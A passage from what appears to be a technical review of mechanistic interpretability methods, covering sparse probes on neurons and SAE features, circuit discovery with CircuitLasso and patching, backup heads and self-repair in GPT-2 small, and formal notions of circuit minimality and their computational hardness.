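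How far a selected set generalises depends on how different the new task is. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) trained L1 probes on five models in six domains, including law, moral judgement and computer code. The probes' average AUROC was 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in a different one. One probe trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgement, so its predictions were usually the wrong way round. The datasets in the re-examination all consisted of open-ended factual questions, which may be why its probes transferred better.

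### Selecting SAE features

A probe can also use SAE features as its predictors, and it might need only a few if each feature stood for one concept. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE features improve probes on 113 classification tasks. In their main experiments on Gemma 2 9B, they selected the 16 or 128 features with the largest mean difference between classes and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty.

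They then asked whether a researcher who already had five other probing methods would benefit from adding SAE probes. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on test data. The SAE probe was chosen in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding it slightly lowered average test performance. It brought no meaningful improvement when training examples were few, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong. When the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, for example by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

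Some of the selected features were unnecessary. The top eight for recognising the phrase "living room" included one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments. Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank the features by relevance and removed the least relevant. On texts that differed from the training data, the best-ranked feature alone had an AUROC 0.024 higher than all eight together. In a task about logical entailment the gain was 0.052, but for recognising politicians they concluded that the probe needed all eight.

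Mean difference scores each feature separately, so it could easily select several features that respond to the same thing. The pruning experiment doesn't show whether the sets contained near-copies or fragments of a single concept, because it removed features for being irrelevant rather than redundant.

Research on training such features provides more direct evidence of near-copies. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replace the SAE's encoder with a separate optimisation for each input. They report that several features can then converge on similar directions, and they penalise similarity between features active on the same input. This reduces redundancy before any selection.

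Choi and colleagues mainly addressed another problem. SAEs trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds can learn substantially different features. Their method improved the agreement between runs by 17.6 per cent over the average of six types of SAE. Repeating a selection in regression leaves the columns unchanged, but retraining an SAE can change the columns themselves, so even a perfectly stable selection method may then return a different set.

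### CircuitLasso

A probe has one target, but a circuit also needs connections between components. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, extend sparse regression to this problem with a method called CircuitLasso. It predicts each component's activation from those of the components that the network computes earlier, using a lasso penalty:

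$$\min_A\ \|X - A^\top X\|_F^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j}|A_{ij}|$$

In this formula, $X$ has one row per component and one column per prompt, the reverse of the earlier regressions. $A_{ij}$ is the coefficient of component $i$ in the prediction of component $j$, and the method fixes it at zero unless $i$ comes earlier in the network than $j$. Each nonzero coefficient becomes an edge in the proposed circuit. Collecting the data takes one ordinary run of the model per prompt, without patching or gradients through the model.

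Yin and colleagues tested it on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. They compared it with edge attribution patching (EAP) and its averaged version, EAP-ig, which both use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge. The error count is the number of missing or wrongly added edges. The table gives averages over 17 tasks.

| Method | Errors | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
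| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 49.1 |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 |

CircuitLasso was about as accurate as the best alternative and three times as fast, but none of the methods was very accurate. The 16 synthetic circuits in the test have an average of 3.3 edges, of which CircuitLasso missed 1.9 and EAP-ig missed 1.65. An empty circuit would average 3.3 errors, compared with about 2.3 for CircuitLasso. Missed edges made up 81 per cent of CircuitLasso's errors, so it added few false edges.

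Some regression methods can provably identify which variables influence which others. Yin and colleagues do not claim this property, called identifiability, for CircuitLasso because transformers violate the necessary assumptions. One assumption is that the data contain every important common cause, but the residual stream carries information from components outside the regression, and SAE features do not fully reconstruct the activations. Another is that there is random noise with particular properties, but a network's activations are fixed once the prompt is fixed, so the regression's errors only reflect how poorly a linear model fits a nonlinear computation. Yin and colleagues therefore describe the output as a sparse summary of the dependencies between components and warn against treating the coefficients as exact causal effects.

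The method's results on GPT-2 small show why this caution is necessary. Using 8,551 sentences from linguistics publications, it connected a feature for hunger and thirst in one layer to a feature for words ending in "-self" in the next. Yin and colleagues think the link is spurious and arose because the two ideas often occur in the same sentences. They also found features for "-self" words in each of five consecutive layers. These features are probably correlated, so a lasso with several of them as predictors may select among them almost arbitrarily.

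### From selected to responsible

A probe finds where a researcher can read information, which may not be where the model uses it. A neuron may respond to a fact that earlier layers computed, and later layers may not use that neuron's output. Patching or scaling the selected neurons tests whether they affect the model's output, and the results so far are mixed.

Removing a single neuron sometimes has a clear effect on a model's predictions. When Gurnee and colleagues set a neuron for French text to zero in the smallest Pythia model, the model's prediction loss on French rose by 8 per cent, with almost no change on other text. Zeroing a French neuron in the largest model raised the loss by only 0.2 per cent. Removing single neurons that predicted facts about people, such as their occupation, had very little effect on the model's ability to classify those people. Gurnee and colleagues suggest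 that either the model had computed the fact earlier or other neurons compensated.

Interventions on hallucination neurons have mostly failed to change how often models answer falsely. Vaddi and Vaddi set the selected neurons to zero in three models, and the hallucination rate changed by 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Zeroing random neurons had no measurable effect either. Vankadaru and colleagues also tried shifting activations along the directions that best separated true from false answers. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, the shifts did not reliably control whether models answered falsely, although the same activations could be used to detect false answers well.

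*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger causal effect. The study looked for neurons in Qwen2.5 32B that predict errors in each part of a reference, such as the author or the year. It selected them with an elastic net, which tends to keep correlated neurons together, and repeated the selection to find stable ones. Suppressing these neurons improved accuracy and amplifying them increased errors, while removing random neurons brought no improvement. The narrower target or the different selection method could explain why this intervention worked, but the study doesn't separate the two.

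It is much safer to infer that selected features are responsible for a behaviour when the behaviour is the probe's own. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on SAE features to predict people's professions from biographies, in data where profession and gender were closely linked. They ranked the features by coefficient, picked out the gender-related ones by hand and set them to zero. With features from Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on balanced data was 77.5 per cent, compared with 69.6 for an uncorrected classifier, and it rose to 95.1 after retraining. The features are the classifier's inputs, so its coefficients directly determine how it uses them. The coefficients do not determine how the language model that produced the activations uses those features.

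### What a redundancy test would repair

Williams and Hannig's test could be adapted to sparse probes by comparing values of $z$ instead of predicted prices, since $z$ is linear in the activations. It would then reject sets with redundant features, such as a set of 16 that includes several near-copies. The test would be most useful after a ranking by mean difference, which does nothing to avoid duplicates.

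The test would not solve the problem that Cavus and colleagues found, because the correlated partners were outside the selected sets. Swapping a selected neuron for its near-copy gives another set of the same size, and both sets could pass the test, as the two pairs of house-price columns did. A researcher would still need to report the groups of interchangeable neurons instead of a single choice.

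The test also cannot establish a causal role, because it uses only recorded activations, which would be the same if the model's later layers did not use the selected neurons. Cavus and colleagues propose a better control for interventions but have not yet run it. It would compare the selected neurons with neurons highly correlated with them, instead of with random neurons from the same layers. If suppressing the correlated neurons had the same effect, the causal role would not be specific to the neurons the probe selected.

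## Correlated activations and backup components: two kinds of redundancy

If a regression target is the sum of two identical columns, $y = x_1 + x_2$, an analyst can drop $x_2$ and refitting will double the coefficient of $x_1$. If these columns are the outputs of two attention heads and a later layer uses their sum, setting $x_2$ to zero halves that sum, because the network is not refitted.

These heads have predictive redundancy because they carry the same information when the model runs without patching. They don't have causal redundancy, in which a behaviour survives the removal of one component because another supplies the effect. Either head alone provides the information, but the later layer receives the full sum only when both are present.

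Causal redundancy can also occur without predictive redundancy. Suppose the outputs of two heads vary independently between 1 and 2 from prompt to prompt, and a later neuron switches on whenever at least one of them is above 0.5. The neuron stays on if a researcher sets one of the outputs to zero, even though neither output helps predict the other.

Refitting and patching differ in the value they in effect substitute for the removed component. In least squares, dropping a column and refitting gives the same predictions as keeping the original coefficients and replacing the column with its best linear prediction from the remaining columns. A researcher could similarly patch the second head in a network with a value predicted from the first, which would leave the sum unchanged. Such a patch tests whether a component carries information that the others lack. Patching with zero, a mean or a value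 from another prompt instead tests how much the later layers depend on the component's output.

### Either, both or the sum

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate. In an OR gate, a component is active if at least one of its inputs is active. In an AND gate, all of its inputs must be active, and in an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately. The table uses a gate with two inputs, whose output is 1 when both are intact. In the last column, one input is restored in a run where both had been patched away.

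| Gate | Fall from patching one away | Fall from patching both away | Rise from restoring one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR: either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND: both needed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER: contributions add | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Patching one component at a time gives both inputs of an OR gate a score of zero, so a ranking would discard both and lose the whole output. It gives each input of an AND gate a score of 1, so the two scores add up to twice the effect of removing both. The single scores add up to the joint effect only in the ADDER gate.

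None of these numbers depends on whether the inputs are correlated. If the inputs of an AND gate are copies of each other, a sparse regression keeps only one, and a circuit with only that input would produce nothing.

A greedy search may keep only one input of an OR gate. It tests one edge at a time and leaves an edge patched if the output hardly changes. Once it has patched the first input, the second becomes essential, so the search keeps it. If it tested the edges in the opposite order, it would keep the other input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives such redundant paths as one reason why repeated searches for a single copying behaviour returned different but interchangeable circuits.

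The opposite search, which restores edges in a fully patched run, finds complete OR gates but misses all or part of each AND gate. Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches and label an edge AND if only the patching search finds it, OR if only the restoring search finds it, and ADDER if both do. The labels are reliable only if the two searches return similar numbers of edges. If the patching search returned many more, some ADDER edges would be labelled AND.

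They tested this on GPT-2 small with the indirect-object task, in which the model must complete the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". Removing a second edge from the same gate made little difference for AND gates and a large difference for ADDER gates, and removing a single edge from an OR gate had little effect. This check is partly circular, because the gates had been labelled using similar interventions. The roles that Wang and colleagues had earlier assigned to the model's heads are better evidence. OR gates received nearly all their edges from components with the same role, whereas AND gates usually combined components with different roles.

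The edges needed to reproduce a behaviour faithfully also differ from those that must be removed to disable it. The smallest fully faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. Disabling the behaviour requires removing every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate. Removing circuits found by the combined search did more damage than removing patching-only circuits with the same number of edges, but the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful. ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than AND or OR gates, so a ranking may capture much of a behaviour even though it fails on OR gates.

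### Preemption in the indirect-object circuit

In a simple OR gate, both inputs are active at the same time, whereas in preemption the backup takes effect only if the primary component fails. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan and colleagues) illustrates preemption with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so removing her throw doesn't change the outcome, even though it was the cause.

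Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small in 2022. Three heads, called name movers, attend from the last position to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. When the researchers removed all three, they found that other heads largely made up for the loss, and listed eight of these as backup name movers. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported that removing a whole layer can trigger similar compensation in the layers after it. They named this the Hydra effect. Researchers also call it self-repair.

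Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the compensation in *Conditional Co-Ablation* by setting heads to zero. The logit difference was 2.57 in the intact model, and the table shows how far it fell.

| Heads set to zero | Sum of the single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primaries | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group can compensate for the loss of the other, as in an OR gate, so removing both does about twice the damage expected from their individual effects. About half of the logit difference remains even with both removed.

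Removing the primaries causes only a small loss because other heads make up for most of their contribution. In the intact model, the primaries directly add 2.52 to the logit difference and the backups add 0.57, while the other 133 heads lower it by 0.77. When the primaries are set to zero, the backups add 1.68 and the other heads add 0.39. The contribution of the eight documented backups therefore rises by 1.11 and that of the other heads by 1.17, so the documented backups account for only about half of the compensation.

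### Holding downstream components fixed

A researcher can measure a primary component's role by preventing its backups from responding. In the rock example, this means assuming that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, so the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw. In a network, the researcher patches the primary and holds some of the later components at their values from the intact run. Researchers who study causation call these fixed components witnesses.

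Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied this to the name movers. Scored alone, the backup name movers got 0.74 and the primary ones 0.14. With other components held fixed as witnesses, the primaries scored higher, at 1.16 to the backups' 0.60. Researchers rarely know in advance which components to hold fixed, so the scores with witnesses are averages over many random choices.

The backups' score of 0.74 also shows that they are active in the intact model, because removing inactive components while the primaries were in place would have no effect.

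Holding every later component fixed can hide a component's effect, because many components work by changing the input to later ones. In the IOI circuit, for example, early heads detect that "John" appears twice, and later heads use this to steer the name movers away from "John". If all the later heads stay at their intact values, patching an early head cannot affect the answer through them. This may be why holding all eligible components fixed led to worse circuits for GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B when Vaidyanathan and colleagues used witnesses in a circuit search.

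### Interaction effects in patching

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain these distortions by comparing two scores for the same component $M$. One is the effect of patching it in an otherwise intact run, and the other is the effect of restoring it in a run where everything else has its value from another prompt. The difference between the scores is the interaction:

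$$\text{interaction} = (Y_{nothing} - Y_M) - (Y_{all\ but\ M} - Y_{all})$$

As before, $Y$ is the measure of the behaviour and the subscript shows what the researcher has patched. In the two-input table, the interaction is -1 for each input of the OR gate, 1 for each input of the AND gate and 0 for the ADDER gate.

They measured both scores for every head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using prompts with three unrelated names as the reference. The name mover L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9) had the highest restoring score, at 2.58. Its interaction was -2.28, so its patching score was only 0.29, the twelfth highest. The four backups that most resemble name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by restoring and between 15th and 128th by patching.

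Ranking by the restoring score fails on other heads. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name were all among the top 26 by patching. They ranked between 19th and 139th by restoring, because restoring one such head has little effect if the heads it works with still have their values from a prompt with no repeated name.

The size of the problem depends on the prompts and the model. If the two prompts differ only slightly, patching moves the activations a short distance and the interaction is small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

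$$|\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2\Psi\|$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and the last factor measures how strongly the function $\Psi$ computed by the later layers curves. For a grammar task whose prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings of GPT-2 small's heads correlated at 0.996. For the indirect-object task with unrelated names the correlation was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

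Interactions are rare in some artificial test models. Of 129 programs compiled into transformers with the tool Tracr, 99 had no measurable interaction for any component. A method can therefore succeed on such models even if it cannot handle backup components.

Whole groups of components also interact. Patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but patching only the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads help the model while the circuit is intact but push it toward the wrong name once the circuit is patched. On the common scale from the first section, the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.61 and a necessity of 1.29. Because the effect of the other 118 heads changes sign, neither an OR gate nor an AND gate describes them.

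The documented backups also fell into different types. Three of the four that resemble name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the primaries were present, so they seem to work alongside the primaries rather than stand in for them. Head L10H2 behaved more like a true backup, and its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the primaries were gone. L11H2 lowered the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but raised it by 0.24 without the primaries. Scoring each head in the intact model cannot separate these cases, because the differences depend on which other heads are present.

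### Conditional co-ablation

Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, looks for components that become more important after a researcher removes a known set of primaries $S$. It measures the effect of setting each remaining component $u$ to zero, once in the intact model and once with $S$ already at zero. The score is the growth between the two:

$$\text{score}(u) = E(z_S - z_{S \cup u}) - E(z_{intact} - z_u)$$

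Here $z$ is the list of logits for the whole vocabulary, and its subscript lists the components set to zero. $E$ measures the size of a change in the logits as the variance of that change across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. A component that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is.

The growth contains every interaction between $u$ and the members of $S$, including those that involve several members at once. Measuring each interaction separately would take a number of runs that grows exponentially with the size of $S$. Conditional co-ablation needs only two evaluations per candidate, which took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for Llama 3.1 8B.

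Gong and colleagues took the three name movers as $S$ and tested whether the method could find the eight documented backups among the other 141 heads. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random backup ranks above a random non-backup head.

| Ranking by | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Effect in the intact model | 0.60 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.67 |
| Effect after removing the primaries | 0.76 |
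| Growth between the two conditions | 0.94 |

The comparison between conditions matters more than how effects are measured, since a gradient-based version also reached an AUROC of 0.94. Knowing one of the three primaries was enough to get this result. When Gong and colleagues instead removed sets of three other heads, chosen to do similar damage at a similar depth, the AUROC fell to about 0.40. The method therefore finds the backups of particular components rather than heads that respond to any disruption.

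They also tested whether the selected heads carry out the repair. After removing the primaries, they held the eight highest-scoring heads at their outputs from the intact model, which stopped them from compensating. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random result varied a lot. Only four of the eight selected heads were documented backups, but the others may also contribute to the repair.

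Another test was less convincing. Removing the primaries and the selected heads should have had the same effect as removing the primaries and the documented backups. The resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, only slightly closer than the 1.24 found with random heads in place of the selected ones. Gong and colleagues describe this as a close match, but 0.99 is a large gap given that removing the primaries and the documented backups lowers the logit difference by only 1.30.

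The advantage over ordinary rankings is also less clear outside GPT-2 small. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues used induction heads, which help a model continue repeated sequences, as the primaries. Removing the primaries along with the ten highest-scoring heads always did more damage than removing them with ten random heads, 6.7 times as much on average. When a gradient-based ranking of the intact models chose the ten heads instead, the average was 6.9 times. Across four kinds of heads in GPT-2 small, the scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with each head's measured share of the repair.

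### Can correlation reveal a backup?

A collinearity criterion uses only ordinary activations, so in principle it can miss a backup completely. Suppose earlier layers compute a quantity $s$ that varies from prompt to prompt. The primary component outputs $p = s$, the backup outputs whatever is missing, $b = s - p$, and the model's answer is $p + b$. In ordinary data $b$ is always zero, so it has no correlation with $p$ or anything else. If a researcher patches $p$ to zero, $b$ becomes $s$ and the answer stays the same.

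Williams and Hannig's test would select $p$ alone, because adding $b$ never changes the prediction. As a circuit, $p$ has faithfulness 1 but necessity 0. No statistic of ordinary activations would show that $b$ is a backup, because a component with no function could also output zero on every prompt.

Gong and colleagues prove a related result by constructing a backup component and an irrelevant component that have the same activation, gradient and patching effect in the intact model. Any score based on these quantities must rank the two equally, although only the backup matters once the primary component is removed. The proof covers scores computed for one component at a time, so it does not by itself rule out using correlations between components.

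In the indirect-object circuit, correlation helps identify backup heads. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how strongly the size of their output correlated with that of the primaries. Without removing anything, this ranking found the documented backups with an AUROC of 0.93, almost as high as that of conditional co-ablation. Unlike $b$ in the example, these backups are already partly active in the intact model, so their activity can vary with that of the primaries.

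Some of this success comes from where the heads are. All eight backups are in the last three of the model's twelve layers, and correlation scores tend to be higher in later layers. Within those three layers, the AUROC was 0.78 for correlation and 0.91 for conditional co-ablation. Removing the heads that correlation selected also matched the documented removal less closely than removing random heads did, with an average difference of 1.79.

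Correlation can suggest candidate backups when they are partly active, but it cannot detect a fully dormant backup in ordinary data. Even when the correlation is detectable, a criterion that rejects redundant sets would exclude the backup because it is nearly a copy of a selected component. The selected circuit could then reproduce the behaviour, but removing it would not disable the behaviour. A researcher could keep a list of the correlated components that the criterion rejected and patch them jointly with the selected ones.

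### A search that found no backup

Some behaviours have no obvious backup. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models choose between animate and inanimate nouns. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for one like "storm". They measured the average logit of about 400 to 450 nouns for people minus that of a similar number of nouns for inanimate things.

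One study ranked edges in GPT-2 small and three newer models of three to four billion parameters by a gradient-based attribution score, then kept the smallest top-ranked set with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. This set contained 1.7 per cent of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and 7 to 13 per cent in the other models. Disabling the behaviour took far fewer edges. Patching only the top 20 left 1 to 6 per cent of the behaviour, and none of the other sets of 20 high-ranking edges tested did similar damage.

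Punzo and colleagues then removed the whole circuit and repeated the search on the remaining edges. The best new circuit had a faithfulness below 0.001 in every model. When they removed only the top 20 edges, the best new circuit had a faithfulness between 0.02 and 0.06.

The initial damage from patching 20 edges is more informative than the repeated search, in which a new circuit could succeed only if part of the remaining network did better than all of it. After the patching, the rest of the network was still intact and could have compensated, but it restored almost nothing. By contrast, removing GPT-2 small's name movers reduced the logit difference by only about a tenth.

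Punzo and colleagues note that their search does not rule out redundancy spread over many edges, or a backup that a different objective or set of prompts would reveal. The model could also have parallel paths that share an early step. The connection from the input to the first MLP block was among the most important in their circuits, and patching it would disable every later path that depends on that block, including any backups.

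## What counts as minimal, and whether the minimal set is unique

A circuit can pass one test of minimality and fail a stricter one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four notions. All four depend on a rule for deciding whether a circuit is faithful, such as a minimum faithfulness score. Given such a rule, a faithful circuit is

- quasi-minimal if it contains at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful,
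- locally minimal if removing any single component makes it unfaithful,
- subset-minimal if removing any group of its components, large or small, makes it unfaithful,
- cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit in the network has fewer components.

A cardinally minimal circuit also meets the other three definitions, and a subset-minimal circuit is always locally minimal. Williams and Hannig's test for regression is closest to cardinal minimality, and their later version for time series, which considers only subgraphs, is closest to subset-minimality.

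### Six components and an XOR

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the four notions with a network that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six components:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network's output is the XOR of all six components. Equal values cancel, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and the output is always $x_2$. A circuit is faithful if it also gives $x_2$ for every input when the components outside it are set to zero.

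Removing any one component from the circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ changes its output. Without $v_1$ the output is 0, and without $v_2$ or $v_3$ it is $x_1 \oplus x_2$. But removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves the output unchanged, because $v_1$ alone equals $x_2$. The circuit is therefore locally minimal but not subset-minimal.

The circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ is subset-minimal because its output is $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$, which neither component gives alone. But it is twice the size of $\{v_1\}$, the only cardinally minimal circuit.

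The circuit $\{v_1, \ldots, v_5\}$ is locally minimal, because removing any one of its five components changes the output. Hadad and colleagues mistakenly give it as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. The pair $\{v_1, v_6\}$ is a correct example, since $v_6$ is always zero and removing it doesn't change the output.

The network has 64 possible sets of components, of which 16 are faithful. The table shows how many satisfy each definition.

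| Notion | Number of circuits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | 16 | $v_1, v_6$ |
| Locally minimal | 8 | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | 5 | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | 1 | $v_1$ |

Quasi-minimality excludes nothing here. Even the whole network qualifies.

### What each search guarantees

The simplest search starts with the whole network and tries removing each component once, leaving it out if the remaining circuit is faithful. This takes one faithfulness test per component. Hadad and colleagues prove only that the search passes through a quasi-minimal circuit. Repeating the pass until no component can be removed without losing faithfulness gives a locally minimal circuit.

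A binary search needs only about 19 tests for 350,208 neurons, whereas repeated passes could need 60 billion. It puts the components in a list and searches for a point where removing one more component from the front breaks the circuit, halving the search range with each test. The resulting circuit is quasi-minimal and may be very large.

On the XOR network, a single pass in any order removes only $v_6$, and further passes change nothing. To reach $v_1$, the search would have to remove $v_2$ and $v_3$ together, and $v_4$ and $v_5$ together. Coordinate descent in regression gets stuck in a similar way, so Hazimeh and Mazumder added exchanges of several predictors at once.

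A single pass is guaranteed to end in a subset-minimal circuit if the faithfulness rule is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. If removing a group of components from the final circuit kept it faithful, removing just one of them would too, because adding the others back cannot make it unfaithful. But the search would already have removed that component.

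| Search | Tests for $n$ components | Guarantee for any rule | Guarantee for a monotonic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | About $\log_2 n$ | Quasi-minimal | Quasi-minimal |
| Single pass | $n$ | Passes through a quasi-minimal circuit | Subset-minimal |
| Repeated passes | Up to about $n^2/2$ | Locally minimal | Subset-minimal |
| Blocking sets | Up to $2^n$ | None | Cardinally minimal |

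Least squares is monotonic, because adding a predictor and refitting the coefficients never worsens the fit to the data. Backward elimination therefore ends in a subset-minimal set, though not always the smallest one. In the earlier example with $y = x_1 + x_2$ and a noisy measurement $x_3$, suppose a set is good enough if its $R^2$ is at least 0.6. Backward elimination drops $x_3$ and then has to keep both $x_1$ and $x_2$, although $x_3$ alone reaches 0.67.

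Faithfulness under patching is not monotonic in general, because restoring a component does not refit the network. For example, adding $v_2$ to the faithful circuit $\{v_1\}$ changes its output to $x_1 \oplus x_2$. In a language model, adding attention heads that favour the wrong answer can also make a circuit less faithful.

Hadad and colleagues prove that a stricter rule is monotonic under certain conditions. The circuit must stay faithful for every input in a region, and for every set of activations the other components could have on inputs from that region or a larger one. If a circuit works whatever the other components do, it also works when one of them has its correct value. But the proof assumes that any mixture of activations from different inputs could also occur on a single input. This is false for exact copies, because no input gives $v_2$ the value 0 and $v_3$ the value 1. It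 is also false when earlier components determine the value of a later one, as they do in any network with several layers.

Hadad and colleagues look for the smallest circuit under a monotonic rule by finding blocking sets, which are groups of components that make the whole network unfaithful when removed together. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. The two inputs of an OR gate form a blocking set together, while each input of an AND gate is a blocking set by itself. The smallest set with a component from every blocking set is the smallest faithful circuit, which is called cardinally minimal.

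A partial list of blocking sets still gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. In tests on small image classifiers, Hadad and colleagues tried blocking sets of up to three components. Some circuits from a single pass matched this bound in size, so no smaller circuit could exist under a monotonic rule.

The apparent minimum also depends on which inputs a researcher tests. Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in a classifier of small colour images. Circuits tested only on sampled inputs had 16 components on average, but fewer than half stayed faithful throughout a small region around those inputs. Circuits proved faithful across the whole region averaged 19 components. Each proof-based search took about 50 minutes, compared with a fraction of a second for sampling.

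### How hard the smallest circuit is to find

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method can always find the smallest faithful circuit in a multilayer perceptron, a network made only of layers of neurons. A circuit is faithful if it gives exactly the network's output when the researcher removes all the other neurons.

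Deciding whether a faithful circuit of at most a given size exists is NP-complete for a single input, which makes it as hard as best-subset selection. If the circuit must be faithful on all possible inputs, a solver has to choose a circuit and confirm that it works on every one. This version is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, which most researchers believe is harder still.

The problem remains hard even when the circuit is small or the network is shallow. Adolfi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can confine the explosive growth in running time to features such as depth, the largest weight or the size of the circuit. Approximation doesn't solve the problem either, because no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

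A quasi-minimal circuit for a given input, by contrast, is easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this explains the mixed results of methods that prune one component at a time. These methods are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which share some useful properties with minimal ones but can contain many unnecessary neurons.

These results describe the worst case, and trained networks could have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way. Researchers can also translate the single-input problem into a standard logic problem that has good solvers. It is not yet known how hard it is to find a subset-minimal circuit when its size doesn't matter.

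Exact solvers for best-subset selection work at useful sizes despite similar worst-case results because they use bounds derived from least squares to discard most sets. Patching has no such general bound, since removing one more component can make an unfaithful circuit faithful.

Another practical option is to search only a short list of candidate components. Adolfi and colleagues prove that checking every combination of removals is feasible if the list is short, however large the network. For example, the three name movers and eight documented backups in GPT-2 small have only 2,048 combinations.

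### Many explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual criteria lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to examine every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its answers perfectly.

They then looked for logic gates, such as AND or OR, whose values matched the neuron activations in each circuit. On average, a circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations, and the 85 circuits together had about 45,500.

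They also searched in the other direction, starting with two logical formulas for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced an intermediate value with its value on another input, in both the formula and the network, and compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula. The network's behaviour therefore did not determine which formula it used or which neurons represented the steps.

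The count of 85 may overstate the number of minimal circuits, because the circuits had to be faithful but not minimal, so some may contain others. In the six-component example, requiring subset-minimality reduces 16 circuits to five. Méloux and colleagues argue that preferring sparse circuits would not settle which explanation is correct, since one extra node is a weak reason to reject an entirely different explanation. A strict size criterion also does not help choose between hundreds of interpretations of the same circuit.

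Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks. The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, even though the count included only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of circuits, so spare capacity may be part of the cause. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

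### Different circuits, one mechanism

Two circuits with different edges may still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a repeated sequence, for example by continuing "A B C D ... A B C" with D. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands in the training data, or from a mixture of all four, and ran a greedy edge search three times for each of these five conditions in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

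In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of edges appeared in all three searches for the same condition. Yet the circuits performed almost equally well on one another's test data. Across the five models, a circuit's accuracy on another search's data was 0.990 to 1.017 times its accuracy on its own data.

Edges that appeared for only one condition had no effect by themselves. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the edges common to all conditions, accuracy on the other conditions rose 81 to 97 per cent as much as accuracy on the condition they came from. In every model except the smallest, the edges selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99 per cent or more of the circuits' performance. Keeping only the edges common to all five was too strict, recovering just 14 per cent in the largest model. The searches had apparently selected different edges for some of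 the same steps.

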